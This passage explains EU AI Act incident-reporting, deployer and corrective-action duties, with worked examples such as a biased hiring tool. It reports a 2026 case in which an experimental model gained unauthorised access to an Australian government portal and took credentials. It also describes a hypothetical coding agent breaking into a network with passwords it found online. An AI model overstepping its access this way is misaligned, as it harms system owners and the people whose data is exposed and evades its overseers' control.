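A provider can still answer these questions badly, but it has to justify inaction in writing. The template has a field for the estimated number of users affected, although the people a hiring tool harms are applicants, not users. It has no box for a widespread infringement, even though that classification shortens the deadline to two days.

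### Keeping records before anything goes wrong

The deadlines start when a developer becomes aware of an incident, so a developer that never looks for incidents may never have to report one. Measure 9.1 of the Code addresses this by requiring signatories to check for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. To make reporting easier, signatories must also tell users and companies that build on their models about any direct reporting channels.

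These sources mainly reveal harm that someone outside the company has noticed. They are less useful when an agent misbehaves during an internal test, because the developer's logs may be the only evidence. According to the Code's preamble, such evidence is often scattered, and a company may have lost or overwritten it by the time it learns of an incident. Signatories therefore accept that they need to track relevant information in advance.

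Measure 9.4 requires them to keep the information they gather for at least five years from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later. It does not require them to keep every log that long, so a developer that routinely deletes its logs after 30 days might comply and still be unable to explain an incident it discovers in the third month.

### A cybersecurity breach from day 0 to day 130

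Suppose a customer uses a signatory's model as a coding agent, and the agent breaks into a logistics company's network. The reports could proceed as follows:

- **Day 0:** The developer finds logs that connect its model to the break-in.
- **Day 5:** The initial report is due. The developer names the victim and the model and describes the events it has reconstructed so far. It records that it does not yet know whether the agent copied customer data.
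- **Day 33:** The first update is due, four weeks after the initial report. The developer now knows that the agent copied delivery addresses, and it corrects its description of the harm.
- **Day 61:** The second update is due. The developer has found that a safeguard failed to stop the agent from using passwords it had found online.
- **Day 70:** The developer has repaired the safeguard, helped the victim secure its network and dealt with the related systemic risk. The incident is now resolved.
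- **Day 130:** The final report is due, including the full root-cause analysis and any connected near misses.

If the developer files its initial report on day 3, the updates are due on days 31 and 59. If it discovers similar breaches in the meantime, it may add them to the same reports, as long as it meets the deadlines for the first breach.

The resolution date deserves scrutiny because the signatory initially decides it. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the signatory has adopted corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The Code sets no deadline for adopting these measures and requires no updates after resolution. If the developer had declared the incident resolved on day 30, it would have owed the AI Office no scheduled report between day 5 and day 90.

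### The Australian Medicare portal breach

A 2026 breach in Australia shows what can go wrong when a company tries to finish its internal inquiry before telling anyone. The case is a useful test of the reasoning behind the EU deadlines, although EU law did not govern it.

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's account. OpenAI had assigned the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model struggled to find the figures and gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health scheme. It ran commands, wrote files and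 retrieved internal files and credentials. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The breach took place on 19 June, local time. OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, a review it began after the Hugging Face incident, and its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. OpenAI notified Services Australia on 10 September by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The government was also slow to pass on the news, and the prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email.

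Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response. Tilo's *OpenAI apologises to Australia for AI breaches* (2026) reports that the company said it had wanted to complete its investigation before giving the affected agencies a detailed account, but admitted that it "should have shared preliminary findings sooner".

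OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave a parliamentary committee a further explanation on 6 October. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that staff had treated the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Kwon said OpenAI had since made its incident reporting immediate.

For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew of a flaw that let an outsider run commands on a government server without a password, but Services Australia did not know about it. Anyone else who found the flaw during the delay could have used it.

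The delayed notice was still inaccurate. The September email said OpenAI's review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the company later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An early report would probably have needed corrections too, but the agency could have started fixing the vulnerability weeks sooner.

If the Code's timetable had applied and the breach had counted as serious, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August and send an update by 14 September. These deadlines would not have shortened the eight weeks between the breach and its discovery, because they start only when the provider becomes aware of the breach. Services Australia also might not have been warned any earlier, because Article 73 and the Code's reporting commitment require reports to public authorities but don't require the provider to tell the victim.

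## What deployers must do: stop use and alert the provider

A provider's reporting deadlines start only when it learns of an incident, often from a customer. For example, an employer can see which applicants its screening tool rejects, but the company that sold the tool may not. Article 26 of the AI Act therefore gives deployers of high-risk systems their own duties, which will apply from December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for products.

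Deployers also hold much of the evidence. A log may record that the tool gave an applicant 41 points out of 100, but only the employer knows that it had set the pass mark at 50, that the applicant had done the same job for ten years and that no recruiter opened the CV. An engineer who has only the score cannot tell whether the tool scored the applicant wrongly or the employer set the pass mark too high.

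### Suspected risks and serious incidents

According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must act both when it suspects a risk and when it has identified a serious incident. The duties differ:

| | Suspected risk | Serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Reason to consider that the system, used as instructed, may present a risk | The deployer has identified a serious incident |
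| Whom to tell | The provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority | First the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities |
| How fast | Without undue delay | Immediately |
| Suspend use? | Yes | Not mentioned |

Future of Life Institute's *Article 79* shows that the Act takes its definition of risk from general product law and limits it to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the product-law definition, a system presents a risk if it could cause harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose. Occasional mistakes may not meet this test, but a system can meet it before anyone is harmed. If an emergency service's program ranks a heart attack as a minor complaint and a dispatcher catches the error in time, Article 73 does not require the provider to report the near miss, but the emergency service may still have to suspend the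 program and alert the provider.

The European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours in its draft guidance on Article 73, but gives no figure for "without undue delay". The deployer must notify the provider first, but does not have to wait for a reply before notifying the authority. This will normally be a national authority, even if the AI Office supervises the provider.

The sentence on serious incidents does not require deployers to suspend use. On its own, it would let an employer report that its tool had discriminated and keep using it. The separate duty to suspend use when a risk is suspected usually applies as well, since a serious incident is normally a good reason to expect more harm. It may not apply if the harm arose only because the deployer ignored the instructions, or if the provider has already replaced the faulty version. The Commission's draft does not discuss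 suspension by deployers. A deployer would be wise to suspend use first and resume only when it can explain why the harm won't recur.

### When the provider does not answer

If the deployer cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer with the necessary changes ("mutatis mutandis"). The Commission's draft treats a provider as unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours. The draft's list of other such situations is unfinished, and the draft does not specify whether an automatic acknowledgement counts as an answer.

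The deployer then has to file the incident report itself. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, it may start with an incomplete report, but it must also investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Because the deployer cannot inspect the model's internals or retrain it, its investigation will mostly cover its own records and settings, and its main corrective measure will be to stop using the system.

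Waiting for the provider uses up the deployer's time to report. The final deadlines in Article 73 run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, which suggests that the deployer's period starts when the deployer itself finds out. A deployer that takes 24 hours to alert the provider and waits another 24 for an answer has used the whole two days allowed for an infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement, so it should draft the report while it waits.

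### Logs and the special rules for police and banks

Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control. If the system runs on the provider's servers, the deployer may have no logs, so it should know in advance how to get them.

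Deployers must keep logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose requires it. A company that recruits graduates once a year would need logs from at least two rounds to check whether a new version of its tool had begun to reject a particular group.

Police forces do not have to disclose sensitive operational data when they raise an alert. Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* defines this as data on preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime, where disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. A force whose face-matching system confuses two people must still alert the provider, but it can leave out details that would expose the investigation. Without those details, the provider may be unable to reproduce the error.

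Financial institutions fulfil "the monitoring obligation" by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial law. They also keep the logs as part of the records that financial law requires. On the better reading of Article 26(5), a bank must still stop using a dangerous credit-scoring program and alert its provider, because the paragraph lists monitoring separately from the duties to inform and suspend. A bank could argue, however, that the exception covers the whole paragraph.

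If the bank cannot reach that provider, the report it files in the provider's place may cover less than other deployers' reports. DORA, the EU law on the digital resilience of financial firms, already requires these firms to report major IT incidents. Where DORA's reporting rules apply, the Commission's draft therefore limits Article 73 reports on credit-scoring and certain insurance systems to breaches of fundamental rights.

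### How alerts fail

Some harm is visible only across many cases. A firm that rejects 11 of its 12 minority applicants each year may be unable to tell bias from chance. A provider with 300 such customers could see the pattern if those customers shared their results. Article 26(5) requires deployers to pass on monitoring information "where relevant". But Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) summarises the Commission's draft as excluding one-off rights violations from reporting, and a deployer that sees only its own cases may mistake a widespread fault for a one-off.

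Staff may also blame themselves. A recruiter who accepts the tool's ranking and later finds that it ranked the best candidate too low may record this as a personal oversight. The draft treats a recruitment tool as an indirect cause when the employer pursues only the applications that passed the tool's first check, but it also excludes harm caused by users' unexpected errors, which makes the "personal oversight" label tempting.

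A correct diagnosis achieves little if the person who makes it cannot stop the system. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior recruiter may have the training but no power to halt hiring in 60 shops. The employer needs to decide beforehand who can suspend the tool, including at weekends, and whom to contact at the provider. An alert sent to a provider's general support address could go unread, as OpenAI's warning to Services Australia did for a day.

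### A screening tool that rejects one ethnic group

Suppose a retail chain uses a Canadian company's tool to sort 4,000 job applications every six months. An importer placed the tool on the EU market. The tool rejects low scorers automatically, so recruiters see only the applicants who pass. Rejected applicants know only about their own rejection. The chain must tell applicants that it uses such a system, which may prompt complaints. In this case, though, a shop manager is the first to notice that nobody from the town's largest minority has reached an interview for months.

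On the morning of Monday 6 March 2028, the personnel department runs 100 pairs of invented CVs through the tool. The two CVs in each pair are identical except for the name. The tool passes 60 of the CVs with majority names and 9 of those with minority names.

Starting with invented CVs is also the right choice legally. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, lets deployers process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect bias only if they cannot do so with other data, including synthetic data. According to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company that relies on this exception may not give other parties access to the sensitive data and must delete it after correcting the bias, if not earlier. The chain could therefore send the provider pass rates by ethnic group, but not a list of applicants' ethnic origins. Article 4a does not require anyone to run such tests.

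The chain should suspend the whole tool in every shop that day and hold any unsent rejections. Switching only minority applicants to human review would leave the suspect system in use for everyone else.

Article 26 does not mention a manual fallback, but without one the chain would have to stop hiring, and managers would soon want the tool back. Reading roughly 670 applications a month at five minutes each would take about 56 hours. Recruiters should apply written criteria without seeing the tool's scores, and begin with rejected applicants whose vacancies are still open.

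Before anyone changes the tool, the chain should preserve:

- the logs, scores and applications as submitted
- the software version, settings and pass mark
- recruiters' decisions and any reasons they recorded
- the invented CVs and their results

The chain should also pause automatic deletion, as far as data protection law allows, and decline software updates. The Commission's draft lists updates, configuration changes and modified log files among the alterations that can affect an investigation. The ban on such alterations binds the provider, and it binds the chain only if the chain has to step in for the provider, which the chain cannot know on Monday.

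It then gives notice in this order:

1. The provider, at once and by Tuesday morning at the latest.
2. The importer.
3. The market surveillance authorities, which must inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights.

Article 26 does not require the chain to tell the rejected applicants about the fault. If the provider has not replied within 24 hours of the alert, the chain must file the Article 73 report itself by 21 March. If the chain has used the tool in the same way in three Member States, the discrimination may be a widespread infringement, in which case the report would be due on Wednesday 8 March.

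### When a deployer becomes the provider

A deployer may also find that the provider's duties are its own. The European Commission's *Article 25* describes three ways in which this can happen:

- The company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

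An employer might change a general chatbot's purpose by using it to rank applicants, since *Article 25* expressly includes general-purpose AI systems. The employer would then have to report and correct serious incidents as the provider. It is less clear whether one recruiter who pastes in CVs for an afternoon changes the chatbot's purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain.

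The chatbot's original provider must normally help the new provider. The Omnibus specifies that this help includes documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. But the original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores such a restriction takes on the provider's duties without a right to that help.

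A well-meant repair can have the same effect. If the retail chain retrained the screening tool to remove the bias, this might count as a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the tool's compliance or purpose. Moving the pass mark within the range the provider allows would normally not count. The chain should therefore suspend the tool and leave any repair beyond such adjustments to the provider.

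### Building on someone else's model

Many companies build products on a model that runs on its developer's servers, which their software reaches through an interface called an API. A start-up that sells a hiring tool built this way is the tool's provider. An employer that builds such a tool for its own use is both provider and deployer, so it has no outside provider to alert.

Neither company normally becomes the provider of the underlying model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that this holds even after modest fine-tuning (further training on the company's own data). A company can become the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original, though this threshold is only indicative. Its duties are then limited to the modification. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the AI Act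 does not settle who is responsible for a modified model, so the threshold rests on the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

After an incident, the start-up can switch off its tool, restrict what it does, rewrite the instructions it sends to the model, add filters or change to another model. It can also save every request and answer. But it usually cannot see the model's parameters, its training data or the developer's internal logs. It may also be unable to reproduce the failure if the developer has since replaced the model behind the API.

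Article 25(4) requires the start-up and the model's developer to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the start-up needs to comply. To be useful after an incident, the agreement should cover how long old model versions stay available, how long the developer keeps logs and whom to contact in an emergency. The Act does not expressly require the start-up to warn the developer about an incident, but the developer may be the only one who can check whether the same fault affects other companies' products.

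## Correcting, withdrawing or recalling a high-risk system

Two provisions of the AI Act govern what a provider must do once it knows that something is wrong with its high-risk system. Article 20 requires corrective action when the system breaches the Act, and Article 73(6) requires an investigation and corrective action after a serious incident. The two often apply together, but either can apply alone. In practice, neither will bind anyone before December 2027.

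### A breach without harm, and harm without a breach

Under Article 20, a provider must act immediately if it considers, or has "reason to consider", that its system does not conform to the Act. The second phrase makes the test objective, so a provider that has ignored months of credible complaints cannot defend itself by saying it still trusted its product. The duty applies even if nobody has been harmed.

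For example, a company that sells exam-marking software to universities might discover in a routine check that its latest version no longer records logs. Article 12, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. If every student received the right mark, there is no serious incident and Article 73 does not apply, but the company must still restore the logging or take the software off the market.

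A provider may have to take corrective action even when its system conforms to the Act. For example, a program that ranks emergency calls might correctly flag 98% of heart attacks, exactly as its instructions state, but miss one, and the caller dies. The program may conform fully, because the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and an acceptable remaining risk rather than perfection. Its provider must still investigate the death and take corrective action under Article 73(6).

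Both provisions apply to the screening tool that passed 60 of 100 CVs with majority names but only 9 when the same CVs had minority names. Article 10 requires providers to check their data for such biases and take appropriate measures against them, so the tool probably breaches the Act. The mass rejection of applicants is also a serious incident.

| | Article 20 | Article 73(6) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reason to consider that the system breaches the Act | A serious incident that the provider has reported |
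| Harm needed? | No | Yes |
| Breach of the Act needed? | Yes | No |
| How fast | Immediately | Without delay after the report |
| Main duties | Repair, withdraw, disable or recall; inform the supply chain | Investigate, assess the risk, correct, cooperate |

Serious incidents probably involve a breach more often than the emergency-call example suggests. Article 9 requires a provider to identify the foreseeable risks of its system, and a serious incident often reveals a foreseeable risk that the provider missed. So after an incident, a provider should assume that Article 20 also applies until it has ruled out a breach.

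### The four remedies

Article 20 lists four remedies: bringing the system into conformity, withdrawing it, disabling it or recalling it. Article 3 defines only withdrawal and recall. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall applies to systems that deployers already have, and covers any measure that aims to return them to the provider, take them out of service or disable their use.

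The Act does not define disabling separately. Disabling a system that deployers already have is legally a form of recall, so a company that remotely switches off its faulty software has recalled it, even if it tells customers that it has "paused the service".

What each remedy involves depends on where the system runs:

| | Software on the provider's servers | Software installed at a customer | Physical product, such as a lift with an AI safety component |
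|---|---|---|---|
| Bring into conformity | Repair one copy for all customers | Send an update and check that each customer installs it | Send a technician to repair or replace the component |
| Withdraw | Accept no new customers | Stop downloads and sales by resellers | Stop sales, including stock in warehouses |
| Disable | Block access | Revoke licences, or ask customers to switch it off | Take the lift out of service |
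| Recall | In practice, the same as disabling | Have customers remove every copy | Take back the component or the product |

Withdrawal alone does not protect anyone from a system already in use. If the provider of the screening tool only stopped selling it, the retail chain and every other customer could keep using it to reject applicants.

Article 20 lets the provider choose the remedy ("as appropriate") and doesn't rank the options. The provider should mainly consider whether the system can harm people while engineers work on it. The exam-marking software can probably stay in use for the few days it takes to restore the logs, if the universities keep their own records of the marks. The provider should switch off the screening tool immediately.

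Switching a system off can also be dangerous. An emergency service that loses its call-ranking program needs dispatchers who can rank calls without it. The Act partly addresses this risk. Under Article 14, overseers must, as appropriate, be able to bring a system to a halt "in a safe state", and Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. A provider that cannot control installed software remotely depends on its customers to act, so its warning must specify which functions they should stop using.

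### Whom the provider must inform

Under Article 20(1), the provider must inform its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers, importers and its authorised representative. The duty covers all deployers of the faulty system, including those that never complained. The Canadian provider of the screening tool would have to inform its importer, its EU representative and every employer in the EU that uses the tool. Article 20 does not require the provider to inform the rejected applicants.

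Under Article 20(2), the provider has to report a breach only when it becomes aware that the system presents a risk within the meaning of Article 79(1), the product-law test of unreasonable danger to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must then immediately investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authorities, as well as any notified body (an outside certification body) that issued a certificate for the system. Most Annex III systems have no such certificate because their providers assess them internally.

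Article 20(2) leaves two gaps. It requires the provider to describe "the nature of the non-compliance", so the provider of the accurate emergency program could argue that it covers only systems that breach the Act. That argument is weak, because the stated trigger is a risk, and authorities can also act against dangerous systems that comply. The second gap, which is harder to close, is that Article 79(1) does not mention property or the environment. If control software at a waterworks causes a spill that kills the fish in a river without endangering anyone, Article 73 applies but Article 20(2) may not.

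When a deployer has reported the risk, the provider must investigate with that deployer. For the screening tool, the retail chain could supply its 200 invented CVs, the software version and its settings. The provider would run the same CVs through the same version with standard settings. If 60 and 9 pass again, the chain's settings are not the cause. The provider could then remove the accents from the minority names. If their scores recover, the fault may be in the step that reads the text rather than in the trained model. Neither company could establish this quickly alone. The sales contract should specify what the deployer must hand over, because Article 20 does not.

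### The duties after a serious incident

The first of the five duties in Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act is to investigate both the incident and the AI system. In the emergency-call case, the provider must establish what happened to the caller and why the program ranked the call as it did. Read literally, the duty begins only once the provider has reported the incident. Article 20(2) has no such condition, so a provider cannot put off investigating a dangerous system by delaying its report.

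The provider must then assess the risk of the incident. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so the assessment must cover possible repeats. If the 40 emergency services using the program together handle 200,000 calls a month, and one call in 10,000 contains the phrasing that caused the error, the provider should expect 20 similar errors a month. If dispatchers catch nine in ten, two callers a month remain in danger, which is a strong reason to restrict the program before anyone fully understands the fault.

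The third duty is corrective action, but Article 73(6) does not specify how much is enough. It is still stricter on corrective action than the Code, because the investigation "shall include" it, whereas under the Code a developer can report that it plans to do nothing. If the error was one of the rare misses that the provider had disclosed, a clearer warning to dispatchers might be enough, though an authority could ask why the provider did not improve the program.

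The provider must also cooperate with the authorities and, where relevant, the notified body. According to Osborne Clarke's text of Article 74, authorities can demand full access to the system's documentation and the data sets used to develop it, where relevant and necessary for their tasks. They can access the source code only if they need it to assess conformity and other tests have proved insufficient. If the system contains another company's general-purpose model and an authority cannot get the information it needs, the authority can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever the Office considers relevant.

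Finally, to protect evidence, the provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

### Repairing the system without destroying the evidence

A provider that repairs its system immediately may make the incident impossible to explain. Retraining can overwrite the model involved in the incident, and an authority that later tests the new version will not see the fault. A system that keeps learning from its users changes even if nobody modifies it, so leaving it running can also destroy evidence.

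Article 73(6) provides narrow protection. It requires notice but not permission, and sets no waiting period, so a provider could email the authority at 10:00 and start changing the system at 10:05. It also refers to investigations that alter the system, so a provider could argue that it doesn't cover a pure repair. In practice, repairs and investigations are hard to separate, because engineers often confirm the cause of a fault by changing something and checking whether the fault disappears. The Commission's draft guidance counts ordinary software updates among the changes that can affect an evaluation. Giving notice takes only one message, so a provider has little reason to argue that a repair is exempt.

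Article 20 demands immediate action while Article 73(6) demands restraint, but a provider can usually satisfy both. Several measures reduce the danger and keep the evidence:

- **Switching the system off.** This stops the harm and leaves the stored model unchanged. It may erase temporary data, such as the notes an AI agent keeps while it works on a task, so engineers should save these first if the delay endangers nobody.
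- **Keeping a frozen copy.** The provider copies the model, code, settings, logs and the inputs from the incident, then repairs the live version. It should also record which outside services the system used, and their versions.
- **Diverting the affected cases.** An emergency service could send every call about chest pain straight to a dispatcher. This works only if the provider knows which cases are affected.
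- **Replacing a physical product.** A copy of the software does not preserve a worn sensor, so the manufacturer should install a new unit and store the old one untouched.

A provider can quickly return to an earlier version, but this helps only if that version lacks the fault. The provider still has to keep the version that failed.

A frozen copy of the system is useful only if others can trust it. The provider can calculate a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files, and send it to the authority with the first report. The provider should also replay the incident on the copy before starting the repair. If the copy does not repeat the error, it is missing a setting or data source, which the provider may still be able to recover from the original system. A provider that uses someone else's model through an API cannot freeze that model, so it has to rely on saved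 requests and answers.

The screening tool's provider would block access for all customers on the first day, copy the system and describe its planned changes to the authority. It would then repair a second copy and run the same 200 CVs through both versions. The comparison would show whether the repair had closed the gap, and the authority could use the untouched copy to check the result.

Copies of logs and applications contain personal data, so the provider should restrict access and keep them only as long as they are needed for the investigation. Under Article 75a, which the Omnibus added, the AI Office can order the provider of a system it supervises to retain all data and documents the Office considers necessary to assess compliance.

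### What the authority does

Under Article 73(8), the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the incident report. If an emergency service alerts the provider to the caller's death on 1 March and the provider reports on the last permitted day, 11 March, the authority has until 18 March.

Withdrawal and recall come from Article 19 of the EU's market surveillance regulation, which provides for them when a product presents a serious risk that cannot be removed any other way. The authority does not have to issue an order in every case. Article 73(11) of the AI Act requires national authorities to notify the Commission of serious incidents "whether or not they have taken action", and an order may be unnecessary if the provider has already switched the system off.

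Seven days is little time, especially if the first report is incomplete. General product law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority issues an order against it, so an authority that wants to order a recall within the seven days will usually have to rely on the exception for urgent cases.

Article 79 sets out a fuller procedure. If the authority has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the whole Act, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups. The text from the Future of Life Institute gives no deadline for this evaluation. Once the authority finds a breach, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The authority can set the period for doing so, up to 15 working days or any shorter limit in the relevant product law.

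If the authority gave the provider of the screening tool such an order on Monday 20 March 2028, the provider would have until Monday 10 April at the latest. It might not have time to retrain and properly test a model, so the realistic way to comply would be to disable the tool by then and repair it afterwards.

The company must correct all the affected systems it has supplied in the EU, not only those in the country whose authority gave the order. If it fails to take adequate action in time, the authority must prohibit or restrict the system on its national market, or withdraw or recall it, and notify the Commission and the other Member States. The measure counts as justified if neither the Commission nor another national authority objects within three months, or within 30 days if the case concerns one of the Act's prohibitions.

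Under the European Commission's *Article 82*, an authority that finds a system dangerous must require the company to remove the risk even if the system complies with the Act. The provider of the emergency-call program could thus have to improve it even though it performed exactly as promised. The authority sets the deadline in such cases, and the limit of 15 working days does not apply. The Commission then decides whether the national measure was justified. This review matters more than usual because the provider has broken no rule it could have consulted in advance.

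### Fines and an uneven gap

A provider that fails to take the corrective action required by Article 20 can be fined. Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties* gives a maximum of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the provider duties listed in Article 16, which include those in Article 20. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €4 million could be fined at most €120,000.

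A provider that reports a death but never investigates it does not clearly face the 3% fine for that failure alone, because neither Article 16 nor Article 99(4), which sets that maximum, lists Article 73. Member States must set their own penalties for other breaches, so the result may differ between countries. An authority could also look for a related breach that the 3% fine does cover, such as a failure to take corrective action under Article 20.

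The gap is smaller for systems under the AI Office's supervision. The new Article 75c, in Osborne Clarke's text, applies the 3% maximum to any breach of the Act, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". A provider that built the underlying general-purpose model itself could therefore be fined more for failing to investigate than one that licensed a model from an unrelated company, although the failure is the same.

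False statements to an authority carry a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, according to INNOQ's *Article 99*. A provider that does not yet know the cause of an incident should say so, because a confident but misleading answer could incur this fine.

### Using the findings to prevent a repeat

Repairing a high-risk AI system deals with a known fault. Article 9 also requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the AI system's life, and to evaluate new risks that emerge from monitoring it in use. The findings of an investigation belong in this risk management system.

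Article 9(2)(d) requires measures against the known and reasonably foreseeable risks identified under point (a), but it does not expressly cover risks discovered through monitoring under point (c). Once an investigation has established such a risk, however, the risk is known and falls under point (a) the next time the provider reviews its assessment. Otherwise, a provider could claim that it only had to evaluate risks discovered through monitoring, not take measures against them.

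Article 9 also sets an order for the response. The provider must first eliminate or reduce the risk through design as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for any remaining risk and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. For the screening tool, the provider would have to correct the model or the text-reading step before relying on human review. A new warning in the manual would not be enough if a technical repair were feasible.

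The provider should also ask why its tests missed the fault. It may have compared results for men and women but never for ethnic groups. It could then make passing the paired-CV test a condition for every new release and set the maximum gap in pass rates in advance. Article 9 requires testing against predefined metrics and thresholds, which makes it harder for the provider to accept a bad result after seeing it.

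*Article 72* requires providers to monitor a system after release by collecting and analysing data on its performance throughout its lifetime. They must follow a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. After the incident, the plan for the screening tool might have employers run the invented CVs every quarter and send back the results. The provider would also need a rule for when a widening gap triggers an investigation. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for Annex III systems start to apply.

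The plan must, where relevant, cover interactions with other AI systems. Repairing one system can cause a fault in another. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, describes a hospital in which one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, but the second was tested with the old scores and may now miss patients who are deteriorating. Article 20 does not require the first system's provider to warn the second system's provider. The hospital uses both systems and may be the only party able to notice the problem.

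### When a repair makes a new system

A repair is a substantial modification if it is unplanned and affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. The law treats the modified system as new, so the provider must carry out a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the high-risk requirements. A deployer that makes a substantial modification can also become a provider.

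Read literally, the definition could require a new assessment even for a repair that brings a non-compliant system into line with the Act, because such a repair affects compliance and the text doesn't say "adversely". CERRE points to a more sensible test in the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules. Under that test, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee, and if the hazard changes or the risk increases. The guide treats software repairs as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. On this approach, a repair that only removes a danger should not require a new assessment, although the guide is not binding.

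For the screening tool, the likely answers are:

| Repair | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Correcting the code that misreads accented letters | Probably not, if nothing else changes |
| Retraining on newer data of the same kind | Not if the provider planned for it and the results stay within the assessed limits |
| Replacing the underlying general-purpose model | Possibly, especially if the first assessment did not anticipate it |
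| Adding an analysis of video interviews | Probably, because it adds new functions and risks |

The need for a new assessment is hardest to judge when the provider retrains a system to remove a bias. Retraining may close the gap between ethnic groups but make the tool less accurate for older applicants. The provider should therefore test the new version on every relevant group before deciding that no new assessment is necessary, because it cannot otherwise tell whether the risk has increased.

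A provider can prepare for corrections by planning and assessing possible changes at the start. Those changes then do not count as substantial modifications, and Article 13 requires the provider to describe them in the instructions for use. The first assessment could, for example, allow retraining as long as overall accuracy stays above 90% and the gap between any two groups stays below three percentage points. A wider plan takes more work at the start and cannot cover unforeseen faults, but it makes later repairs faster.

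If a new assessment is necessary, the provider can reuse part of the old one, because the Blue Guide does not require repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect. The provider of the screening tool can also carry out the assessment itself. Assessment may take much longer for a product that needs an outside certification body, and the manufacturer should not supply the modified version in the meantime. If the old version is too dangerous to use, customers may have no version they can use during that period.

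This gives providers a reason to prefer many small patches to one thorough repair. CERRE suggests that the AI Office could require a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates adds up to a substantial modification. It also warns against a definition so broad that companies stop improving their products. Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition, were among the members that supported or contributed to the paper's series. The concern is still reasonable, because a provider that faces months of reassessment for repairing a dangerous system has less reason to look for the underlying fault.

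## Finding the root cause when a general-purpose model is involved

The provider of a hiring tool may be able to trace a fault to one step, such as code that misreads accented letters. The developer of a general-purpose model can rarely do this, because most of the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. A signatory of the Code must still give the AI Office a root-cause analysis, which means examining the conditions that made the incident possible, not just its immediate trigger.

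EU law does not prescribe a method for finding the root cause. The incident duty in Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act does not mention causes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) noted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the third draft of the Code required a root-cause analysis, but that the EU had not described how to carry one out or what evidence to use. The final Code lists what the analysis must cover but leaves the method to the developer. A developer could therefore write that an agent reached the internet because of a configuration error, and argue that it had found the cause.

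### Five layers of cause

That explanation may be true and still leave out most of what went wrong. Take the coding agent that broke into a logistics company with passwords it had found online. Its developer needs to keep five layers apart:

| Layer | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model's dispositions | Does it tend to use passwords it finds, or was this a freak event? | Repeated runs of the same model version |
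| Training | Did training reward similar behaviour? | Training tasks, rewards and earlier saved versions |
| Software and permissions | What could the agent reach, and what had its instructions ruled out? | Instructions, access rights, network settings |
| Monitoring | Did anyone or anything notice, and how soon? | Alerts and the responses to them |
| The organisation's decisions | Why did staff accept these risks? | Records of decisions, interviews |

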